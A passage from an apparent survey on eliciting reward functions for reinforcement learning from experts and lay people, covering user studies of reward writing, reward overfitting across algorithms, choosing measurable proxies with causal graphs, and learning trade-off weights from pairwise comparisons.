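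People make a similar mistake when they give rewards in person. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. They tended to reward every correct step. A dog that took each reward to mean "yes, that's right" would learn the path, but one that wanted as much reward as possible would walk back and forth along the path and never enter the house.

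Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people online for a similar task, teaching a dog to go home from any of four tiles in a row. The researchers proved that a perfect teacher could train every learner in the family they studied equally fast, so differences in people's success would reveal what people assume about learners. People did best with dogs that learned quickly from each reward and gave little weight to future ones, so that each reward served almost entirely as feedback on the dog's last action.

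Choosing a low discount factor wouldn't solve the problem in Hungry-Thirsty, because the food is at least three steps from the water and an agent that ignores the future has no incentive to make the trip.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A valid reward can still work poorly for learning, and how poorly depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it does better than an alternative with a particular algorithm and settings but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data.

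They began with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, made by giving each state one of nine values and excluding some functions that were obviously wrong. They trained ten agents on each, counted all the steps in training when the agents were not hungry, and ranked the rewards by this score. They then changed one setting and ranked them again. Comparing algorithms took far more computation, so for that they used 107 rewards that participants had written and that were valid in easy layouts. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning are standard learning algorithms.

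| Settings or algorithms compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
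| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

With a correlation of 0.07, a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 is only slightly more likely than not to beat it at 0.8. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since an average over ten agents is not very precise and random error pulls correlations towards zero. But the largest differences were real. One reward gave −1 in every state except the best, which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 further trials, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

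To look for overfitting, the researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using PPO, DDQN and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the person had tried and rejected clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored about 1,000.

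This definition of overfitting is generous, because a participant counts if any rejected reward beats the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. The winning margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs is also just four steps per run. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%). They also used standard settings rather than each participant's own, so the test doesn't show that the submitted reward was the best one for the setup its author chose. Still, many participants rejected a reward that was better than the one they submitted.

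For a domain expert, approving a trained agent is therefore not the same as approving its reward function, because the same reward may produce a much worse agent if the practitioner later switches to another algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The expert could then review the task definition without working out which numbers are only there for the algorithm.

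### People without training

People who aren't practitioners might do even worse. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this on people recruited online. Serena Booth co-wrote both studies. The researchers expected people to find it easier to specify a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) than a reward function.

In the main study, 15 participants each watched videos of three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. For each task, they specified the behaviour shown once as a goal and once as a reward. For the goal, they picked facts from a list of six or seven. For the reward, they filled in a table with a score for taking each action while each fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers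 counted a reward as correct if the best policy under it reproduced the video.

They then ran two variants. In one, five new participants did the same three tasks, but the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true. In the other, 15 new participants did only the suitcase task and scored facts alone, without actions.

| Result | Main study: goals | Main study: rewards | Highlighted videos: goals | Highlighted videos: rewards | Scores for facts only: goals | Scores for facts only: rewards |
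| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with more detail than necessary | 6 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct, but other behaviour scores equally well | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total answers | 45 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the main study, 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. Most of the wrong goals included something that was true only in the middle of the video. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end. They were describing how to do the task instead of how it should end. A reward function can include that kind of description because it can give points for steps along the way.

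The advantage for rewards disappeared once the videos highlighted the facts that stopped being true. In that version, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct, a difference of one answer. When participants scored facts alone, goals and rewards tied at 67%. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions in the main study had helped people write rewards. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since fewer rewards were correct with actions (47%) than without them (67%), although the participants were different and the version without actions covered only one task.

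In the main study, participants found writing a reward more mentally demanding than writing a goal (12.7 against 9.4 out of 20) and took about 80% longer to do it. Most found goals easier (87%) and more intuitive (73%). They also seem to have thought they did better with goals, rating their own performance at 14.2 out of 20, against 10.2 for rewards, although they had done much worse. A practitioner who asks an expert for a goal because it feels more natural should therefore check it as carefully as they would a reward.

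Reading a reward was easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in mental demand or time. This suggests that an expert could usefully review a practitioner's reward function, at least when it is a small table of scores and the alternatives are shown on screen.

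### Whether only practitioners can write rewards

In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 47% of practitioners submitted a valid reward, and in the main goals study, 47% of the rewards that lay people wrote were correct. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that training makes no difference.

The tasks were very different. Rani and colleagues' participants saw exactly the behaviour they had to produce, from one starting point and with no randomness, whereas the practitioners had to write a reward that worked in 12 layouts with random thirst. Rani and colleagues also point out that agents in their tasks could not get stuck in loops. Endless drinking is a loop, so a participant who reasoned like P25 might still have written a correct reward. Their scoring was also more lenient, because a reward counted as correct even if other behaviour scored equally well, so a table full of zeros would be correct.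 Only 4 of the 45 rewards in the main study counted as correct because of this rule, and without them the share of correct rewards would be 38%.

The samples are also small. The 45 answers came from 15 people, so they are not independent, and one variant had only five participants. Not all participants were novices, since a third of those in the main study had taken an AI course and one claimed to be an expert. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

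Together, the studies still weaken the premise that only practitioners can write rewards. Most of the practitioners made errors on a toy problem, while many lay people wrote a correct reward for an easier one. The difficulty of the task may matter more than who writes the reward, especially whether the agent can gain reward by repeating something. When it can, Ho and colleagues' results give little reason to expect lay people to do better than P25.

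There is also more direct evidence that training helps. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, invited non-experts to write rewards for simulated robot tasks. These were worse than the rewards that experts had written, and agents that trained on them with PPO often failed. The researchers' answer was to treat each person's reward as a set of hints and add a check:

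maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Here J is the expected return from a reward for real success at the task, H is the expected return from the hints, and π_H is a policy trained on the hints alone. The agent may follow the hints as long as it does at least as well at the real task as π_H. With this method, agents trained on the non-experts' rewards could match the performance achieved with experts' rewards. Lee and colleagues also found that shaping methods guaranteed to preserve the best policy often did worse in practice than training on the hints alone, which may help explain why practitioners rarely use these methods.

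The check still depends on someone writing J correctly. It also only requires the agent to do as well as π_H, which doesn't help if the hints are as bad as P25's. A policy trained on those hints could spend all its time at the water and never eat, and then every other policy would pass the check.

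## Turning what the expert wants into measurable terms

When a driver says "never tailgate", the practitioner first has to find out what the driver hopes to achieve. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter to someone in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. For an oil pipeline, the fundamental objectives are saving lives and protecting the environment. Following safety procedures is a means objective because it helps to ensure sound construction, which is itself a means of reducing accidents and so of achieving the fundamental objectives.

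The practitioner finds the fundamental objectives by repeatedly asking why something matters. One driver may avoid tailgating because the car ahead could stop suddenly and people could get hurt, and another because it frightens the person in front, so the same preference can reflect different objectives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of students, some of whom value knowledge for its own sake and others only for the salary it brings.

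The practitioner has to stop asking why a goal matters at some point. A driver wants to "get there by nine" to make a meeting, which matters for keeping a job, which pays the rent. Bond and colleagues define a fundamental objective as an end in itself for the situation at hand, which suggests where to stop. The car can affect the driver's rent only by arriving on time, so the practitioner can stop at arrival time.

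Keeney warns that scoring both means and ends counts the same thing twice. If a reward function penalises both tailgating and collisions, it counts the danger of tailgating once directly and again through the resulting crashes. Outcomes can also overlap, as in a reward Knox and colleagues describe that has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs component.

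### Objectives the expert leaves out

People overlook many of their own objectives. Bond and colleagues asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to spend a week thinking about what they wanted from it. The 28 who finished the study then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 29. They ticked 14.8 on average, and had thought of fewer than half of these themselves. They rated those they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had listed. In another of their studies, about choosing a business school, 35% of participants had failed to list the objective that they ranked first a week later.

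People shown a list of plausible objectives may tick some they don't care about. To check for this, the researchers included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it at only 2.9. The check is fairly weak because few interns expect to mentor anyone. However, the students were generous when they matched their own lists to the researchers' list, so they may have missed even more objectives than were counted.

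In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that prompts helped people list more objectives without lowering their quality. The prompt was either a set of category names or a challenge to do better, with a warning that important objectives were missing. Keeney advises people to write a wish list, double its length, and then consider what is good or bad about particular alternatives. Keeney also recommends questioning people separately, because members of a group tend to anchor on each other's ideas.

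A team working on a driving project can take its categories from Knox and colleagues' list of what a trip can affect: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Any category the team leaves out won't affect the reward. If the reward includes progress but not passengers' experience, for example, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

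An expert may also struggle to put an objective into words. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They asked 26 users of programming software to write five requirements each, in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". The last part gives a reason, which Keeney also asks for. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reworded the requirements, and the participants compared the two versions.

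Participants typically rated the new version "better" on all four qualities: fit with what they meant, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity. For 43% of the 130 requirements, they said the model had added something important that they had left out. They reported errors in seven requirements. Experienced users reported six of those, so novices may have overlooked some errors. Nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus.

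The participants knew that an AI system had done the rewording, and the study didn't compare it with a human editor or with giving participants a second try. It also had no equivalent of the bogus objective, so we can't tell how often people accepted an addition just because it sounded sensible. Rewording seems a good way to start a conversation with an expert, but the expert still has to check each addition.

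### From objectives to measurements

The first step of Shi and Knox's method, which they illustrate with a car trip, uses Keeney's question. They list a task's objectives, ask why each one matters, and repeat until the fundamental objectives cover everything on the original list. They then choose at least one outcome variable for each fundamental objective, a measurable quantity that serves as its proxy.

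| What someone might say first | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or peak jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

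The first row shows why this is worth doing. A car that loses points for traffic might take a half-hour detour around a five-minute jam, while one that loses points for each second would take the detour only if it saved time. But trip duration isn't quite right for a driver who has to arrive by nine. This driver gains little by arriving at 8:40 instead of 8:50 but could lose a lot by arriving at 9:10 instead of 9:00. The number of minutes the driver arrives after nine would be a better variable.

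Peak acceleration is a poor measure of collisions because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child scores worse than one that scrapes gently along a parked van. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say that a good measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (practical to obtain) and understandable. Peak acceleration is unambiguous and easy to record, but it doesn't measure collisions directly.

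Even a measure that seems direct can be flawed. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the share of the route completed. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Passenger experience is even harder to measure, because people can be frightened when a driver brakes later than they would, even if the driver saw the hazard in good time. A survey might detect this fear, but it relies on self-report, and passengers may not want one after every trip. Another possible measure is whether they use the service again, but that is known only long after the trip.

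Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems with proxies. If an objective has no measurable proxy, they suggest breaking it into more concrete objectives that have one. Discomfort, for example, might become hard braking and sharp turns. If a proxy isn't available during training, they suggest replacing it with one of its causes. A simulator has no passengers to survey, so hard braking might have to stand in for dissatisfaction. If an agent could game a proxy, they suggest adding others, so that the agent can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want.

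The third remedy works only if the proxies have different loopholes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives the example of universities that rejected the best-qualified applicants to appear more selective. Also counting the qualifications of the students who enrol would penalize this. But following distance, low speed and gentle braking, all proxies for safety, share a loophole, because a parked car scores perfectly on all three.

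Proxies can also distort the expert's own judgement. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) asked people to weigh the cost of pollution control against pollution-related illness, and then against emissions, which matter because they cause illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions too much weight by the standard of expected utility theory. They seemed to rely on a general sense of how important the subject was, without working out how much of one thing they would trade for another. A driver asked how many minutes a metre of following distance is worth might similarly answer that safety comes first. This tendency could affect Shi and Knox's third step, which fits weights to the expert's comparisons.

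*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores getting around the problem by modelling separately how the measurements predict each objective and how much the person values each objective. How often a two-metre gap leads to a crash is a question of fact, and accident data may be a better guide to it than the driver's judgment. The driver and other stakeholders should decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash.

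### Choosing terms with a causal graph

The first step usually produces more variables than the reward function needs, and many of them overlap. Shi and Knox's second step selects a low-cost subset, where a variable's cost can reflect both the effort of measuring it and the quality of the measurement. This step uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The practitioner marks the variables that the reward function must account for, which Shi and Knox call demand nodes.

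A selection of variables covers a variable v if either of these is true:

- v is in the selection.
- v has at least one cause in the graph, and the selection covers every direct cause of v.

The definition is recursive, so checking whether a variable is covered may mean checking its causes, then their causes, and so on. A variable with no causes, called a source, counts as covered only if it is in the selection.

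Suppose a driver and a practitioner draw the following graph, and the reward function must account for trip duration, discomfort and collisions. Speed is easy to measure because the car records it constantly. Discomfort and collisions are harder to measure, since discomfort requires a survey and collisions are rare.

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | None | 1 |
| Following distance | None | 2 |
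| Hard braking | Speed, following distance | 2 |
| Trip duration | Speed | 1 |
| Discomfort | Hard braking | 8 |
| Collisions | Speed, following distance | 10 |

Selecting the three required variables themselves costs 19. Replacing discomfort with hard braking, its only cause, lowers the cost to 13. Speed and following distance cover all three required variables at a cost of 3. Speed and hard braking also cost 3, but they don't cover collisions because following distance is a source and isn't selected.

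A computer can easily try all 64 subsets of six variables, but sixty variables have far too many subsets to try. Shi and Knox avoid the search by proving that a selection covers the demand nodes exactly when it blocks every path to them from a source. If a path has no selected variable, its source is uncovered, so the next variable has an uncovered cause and is uncovered too, and so on to the demand node at the end. Conversely, an uncovered variable is unselected and either is a source or has an uncovered cause, so tracing uncovered causes upwards always leads to a source along an unblocked path.

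This turns the problem into finding a minimum cut, the set of pipes with the least total capacity whose removal stops all flow through a network. Shi and Knox split each variable into an entrance and an exit, joined by a pipe whose capacity is the variable's cost. Each arrow in the graph becomes a pipe of unlimited capacity, so the minimum cut never includes one. They add a supply that feeds all the sources and a drain that empties all the demand nodes. The capacity of the minimum cut equals the greatest possible flow, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time. In the example, 1 unit can flow through speed and 2 through following distance, and all 3 can continue through collisions. The greatest flow is therefore 3, so no cover has a total cost below 3.

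The practitioner knows what the sensors record and what the simulator can reproduce, and so can estimate how hard each variable would be to measure or simulate. The driver knows the causes and the exceptions. A safe gap on a dry road is too short on ice, and a ball rolling into the street may mean a child is about to follow. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the driver may never mention the ball when drawing the graph. A practitioner who rides along can ask why the car slowed and then add the missing cause.

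### When a cause can replace an outcome

In the example, the cheapest cover produces a reward function with terms only for speed and following distance, and none for what the driver cares about: collisions, discomfort and trip duration. This conflicts with Knox and colleagues' advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They judged that 13 of the 19 published driving papers they reviewed broke this rule, in some cases by rewarding distance from other vehicles. Shi and Knox say their method reduces reward hacking because it bases reward terms on people's objectives and not on intermediate behaviour, but the second step can reintroduce terms for that behaviour.

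Rewarding an agent for how it does a task can have odd results. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a reward for staying near the centre of the lane with safety rewards can leave a car trailing slowly behind others. The survey still describes reward shaping as useful for now.

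Coverage considers whether one variable affects another, but not how much or in which direction. Higher speed shortens the trip and makes a crash more likely, but Shi and Knox's reward is a weighted sum, so speed gets only one weight. On an empty road, where following distance doesn't matter, the highest-scoring speed is therefore either the fastest or the slowest the car can go. A driver who would rather do 50 km/h than either 20 or 90 can't express that preference. The practitioner could add a term for the square of speed, but the graph doesn't show that it's needed.

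Adding a missing cause doesn't always help either. Suppose the driver remembers ice, and the practitioner adds road surface as another cause of collisions, at a cost of 4. The lowest-cost cover is now speed, following distance and road surface, with a total cost of 7. But on any given road, the road-surface term adds the same amount however the car drives, so it doesn't reward the car for slowing down on ice.

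Trip time and collisions affect each other, but Shi and Knox's graph can't contain loops, so they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. This would be a problem if the graph showed no other cause of collisions, because a reward for short trips would then count as covering collisions too.

A substitution is safe under stricter conditions. Let y be an outcome with weight w, and let x be the list of causes that will replace it. Suppose that, for every policy the agent might learn,

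E[y | x] = a + b·x

where a and b are fixed. Replacing wy with wb·x then lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, wa, and so keeps the policies in the same order. For this to hold, x has to capture every way in which the agent can affect the outcome, and the effect has to be linear. The formula also has to stay accurate for any strange behaviour that training might produce, as well as for normal driving.

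If the price of fuel is fixed, designers can safely measure litres used instead of the fuel bill. But following distance and speed are not safe substitutes for counting collisions. People who keep a good distance may crash less partly because they are careful in other ways, and an agent can learn to keep its distance while ignoring pedestrians.

A practitioner could discourage bad substitutions by assigning unreliable proxies a higher cost. If following distance has a cost of 20, the lowest-cost cover includes collisions again, with a total cost of 13. But the practitioner has to know in advance that following distance is unreliable. Each variable also has just one cost, whatever it replaces, so one cost can't reflect that following distance may be a reasonable proxy for frightening the driver in front but a poor one for collisions.

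Keeping outcomes in the reward function whenever anyone can measure them would be simpler. Collisions are easy to record in a simulator, so there is little reason to leave them out of the reward function in that setting. If the agent then learns too slowly, the practitioner can add shaping as a separate function, as Knox recommends, and fade it out during training. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the minimum-cost cover, but they report no trials with experts or trained agents, so it isn't clear how often it would drop an important outcome in practice.

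### Preferences about more than one step

The passenger who wanted to take the scenic road one way and the motorway the other needed a state that recorded the outward route. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such limits on step-by-step rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one of their examples, the state is an agent's position on a grid, and the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

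Suppose the agent sometimes slips and could end up on any square. If always moving right and always moving up both earn the highest return, the two moves must be equally good on every square. An agent that keeps switching between them will therefore score just as well, so no reward function can give only the consistent policies the highest return. Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves the problem, because the reward function can then penalise every change of direction.

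Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, rewards could express only some of the tasks. Their polynomial-time test calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, then solves a set of linear constraints to find a reward under which those policies beat the rest, or reports that none exists. The test requires a complete model of a finite environment, and no driver could list every acceptable policy for a real road. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the practitioner needs to know where the car will drive.

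A practitioner can roughly apply the test to each reward term by asking whether someone who saw only the current step could work out how many points to give. Peak acceleration fails because the points depend on the hardest braking so far. The practitioner could add that earlier peak to the state and penalise the car only when it exceeds it. But after one violent stop, the car could then make any number of equally violent stops without further penalty. A driver told this would probably ask the practitioner to count the hard stops instead.

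## Setting the weights from the expert's comparisons

A driver who wants the car to count hard stops must also decide how much each one matters. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. Here, the trade-off is the number of extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid one hard stop. People are bad at answering questions like how important smooth braking is compared with speed.

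### Why not ask for the weights

"Comfort matters twice as much as time" has no definite meaning until someone says how much comfort and how much time. Decision analysts often score each option from 0 for the worst value on offer to 10 for the best, so a weight reflects the importance of the whole gap between the two. If the gap widens, the weight should grow in proportion. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust their weights too little.

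The size of the error depends on how the question is asked. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking, and *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports the results on an index where 0 means ignoring the range and 1 means adjusting for it fully. People who stated importance directly scored 0.12. Those who weighed the swing from worst to best on one attribute against the swings on the others scored 0.62, and those who made explicit trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

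Monat illustrates the damage with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest of three cars, a Cavalier, costs $15,900. The most expensive, an Accord, costs $16,100 and is the best on every other criterion. On scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7.0 to 3.0 because it is $200 cheaper. Adjusting fully for the small range of prices cuts the weight on price to about 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. At an index of 0.62, the weight on price falls only to about 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

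Monat would let people keep their importance weights and would set the ends of each scale at what they consider terrible and excellent, regardless of the available options. Comparisons don't need a scale. A driver choosing between a 26-minute trip with no hard stops and a 20-minute trip with three can see the amounts involved. Fischer's results suggest that this should help, since people adjusted better when the task made them compare amounts, though their adjustment was still below 1 even on the trade-off questions.

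### Turning answers into limits on the weights

Shi and Knox assume a linear reward. If x₁(τ), …, xₙ(τ) are the measurements of a trajectory τ, its return is

G(τ) = w₁x₁(τ) + w₂x₂(τ) + … + wₙxₙ(τ)

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the practitioner can fix one of them. Suppose a trip costs its minutes plus w for each hard stop, and its return is minus that cost. The only unknown is then w, the driver's trade-off in minutes per hard stop. Each answer puts a limit on it:

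| The driver prefers | To | So | Range left for w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 minutes, no hard stops | 20 minutes, three hard stops | 26 < 20 + 3w | Above 2 |
| 20 minutes, one hard stop | 25 minutes, no hard stops | 20 + w < 25 | 2 to 5 |
| 27 minutes, no hard stops | 20 minutes, two hard stops | 27 < 20 + 2w | 3.5 to 5 |

The third question tested 3.5, the middle of the range from 2 to 5. The next should test 4.25, for example by offering 20 minutes with two hard stops or 28.5 minutes with none. Either answer halves the range, and after four more answers it would be less than a tenth of a minute wide.

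The same idea works with more terms. Preferring trip A to trip B means that w·(x(A) − x(B)) ≥ 0, where w and x are now lists of weights and measurements. The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes how a robot can intersect the sets of weights that fit each answer, leaving the region of weights that fit all the answers.

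Shi and Knox choose each question so that its boundary passes through the middle of the region. One definition of the middle is the analytic centre, the point with the greatest product of distances to the existing boundaries. Their program then constructs two trips whose measurements differ in the proportions that produce the new boundary. These boundaries, called cutting planes, predate their use in reward design. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) compares its cuts with those of a method from 2004.

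According to Shi and Knox, the method needs O(n log κ) questions. κ is nR/ε, where n is the number of reward terms, R is the size of the initial box of weights and ε is the error the practitioner will tolerate. The number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of terms, and each tenfold gain in precision adds about the same number of questions. The notation leaves out a constant factor, so a practitioner can't use it to estimate how long the expert's session will take.

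*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) states that the analytic-centre method has no such limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given error in the weights. The two claims seem to differ because Shi and Knox's bound is based on how much volume each cut removes, and a region with very little volume can still be long in one direction. The expert's answers would then have settled most of the trade-offs but left one very uncertain. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the method can stall in this way, so after 30 questions they switch to a procedure with a proven limit on the expected number of questions.

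### A trial with people

Zilberstein and colleagues tried their two-stage method on 26 people from academic communities. Participants compared invented results for the US heart transplant system on six measures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. On each screen they picked one of two sets of results or answered "too close to call".

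Participants needed 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. They then answered ten random questions, and the weights learned from their earlier answers predicted 75.8% of these correctly, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" answers. Many of the wrong predictions involved near-ties. When the researchers did not count a prediction as wrong if the two options' scores differed by at most 0.1, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

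This is fairly good support for a linear reward. The researchers also gave language models 13 participants' answers and written explanations, to see whether a more flexible predictor would do better. The best model predicted 79.2% of those participants' answers, against 82.3% for the linear weights. However, the researchers left out people who quit, after about eight questions on average, and who may have found the comparisons hardest. The trial also doesn't show how surgeons or patients would answer.

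### Mistaken answers

The cutting-plane method treats every answer as correct. Suppose the driver's true w is 4, but the driver mistakenly picks the 20-minute trip with two hard stops on the third question. The range becomes 2 to 3.5, which excludes the true value. Every later question tests a value inside that range, so even a driver who makes no more mistakes will keep answering that w is higher, and the range will close in on 3.5 instead of 4.

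The usual alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats answers as partly random:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 6 it is 99.8%. The program looks for the weights that make the expert's actual answers most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen trajectory preferred to rejected one)

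*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this model as logistic regression on differences in reward, and says it is useful because its loss is simple, not because it captures everything that affects a preference. Economists call it the binary logit model of choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the model makes a hidden assumption about social choice when the people answering disagree. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proposes a different loss, Soft-TAC.

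With the three correct answers in the table, the Bradley–Terry estimate of w is about 4.3, close to the middle of the range. If the driver gets the third question wrong, the estimate drops to about 2.6. If the practitioner then repeats that question twice and the driver answers correctly both times, the estimate rises to about 3.8. These figures assume that the driver picks the better option 73% of the time when the two options differ in cost by one minute. For a more consistent driver, the model would need a larger scale, which the practitioner can also estimate from the answers.

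Mistakes are common enough to matter. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, the 82 participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on pairs where people were divided. Participants also changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult.

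A cutting-plane program chooses pairs of options that are nearly tied, because these difficult comparisons are the most informative. If the expert had a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, the chance of answering 40 questions without a mistake would be about 1.5%. A mistake about a near-tie would often do little damage because it excludes the true weights only narrowly, but a careless click on an easy question would do more.

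One remedy is to allow a margin of error, as Zilberstein and colleagues do. An answer then rules out only weights that would make it wrong by more than the margin. With a margin of two minutes, the driver's slip would rule out values of w above 4.5, and the true value would stay in the range. But correct answers also rule out fewer weights, so the range may stay wider than the practitioner would like.

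Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test whether active learning, which picks the questions expected to be most informative, still beats asking random questions when answers are unreliable. A Bayesian method, which keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences, still needed fewer questions when the simulated people were most likely to make mistakes on near-ties. It also recovered from a change of mind when there were only a few features to weigh. When preferences changed drastically and there were many features, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. It also lost its advantage when the simulated person decided very differently from the model, for example by using a decision tree when the model was linear.

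The cutting-plane method can hide that last problem. The nurse in the earlier example prefers light dosing both to heavy dosing and to none, but no weighted sum fits both preferences. After the nurse chooses light dosing over heavy, the weight on pain relief can be at most 0.4. The program can then calculate that light dosing scores lower than none, so it never asks the nurse to compare the two, and the nurse's disagreement goes undetected. The answers can't conflict, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage, but only because the program avoids questions that could reveal a conflict. A practitioner should also ask some questions whose answers the weights already predict, as Zilberstein and colleagues did with their ten random questions.

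### Judging trips that never happened

Because Shi and Knox invent the trips, they can ask exactly the question they need. They can also round the numbers to make the question easier to read, or make the trips more like ones the expert would recognise. Rounding 28.5 minutes to 28 would test a w of 4 instead of 4.25, which does little harm if the program records the rounded figure.

The harder problem is that a row of numbers leaves out most of the trip. Three hard stops could mean three near misses, or three careful responses to children in the road. Two drivers with the same trade-off might answer differently because they imagine different trips, and the same driver might answer differently on different days. Some invented trips may also be impossible, such as a quick drive with 15 hard stops through an empty town.

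Zilberstein and colleagues avoid extreme cases and show differences in familiar units, such as 692 fewer deaths a year. Their results suggest that people can give useful answers about invented outcomes. But this may not extend to driving, because people normally see transplant results as statistics and know a car trip from experience. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* also describes a way to learn weights from imagined trajectories, though in one evaluation a program supplied the preferences.

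Video clips of real or simulated driving show more of what happened and may remind the expert of an objective that nobody listed. However, clips usually show only part of a trip, so it is less clear what the expert is judging.

### What a preference between clips means

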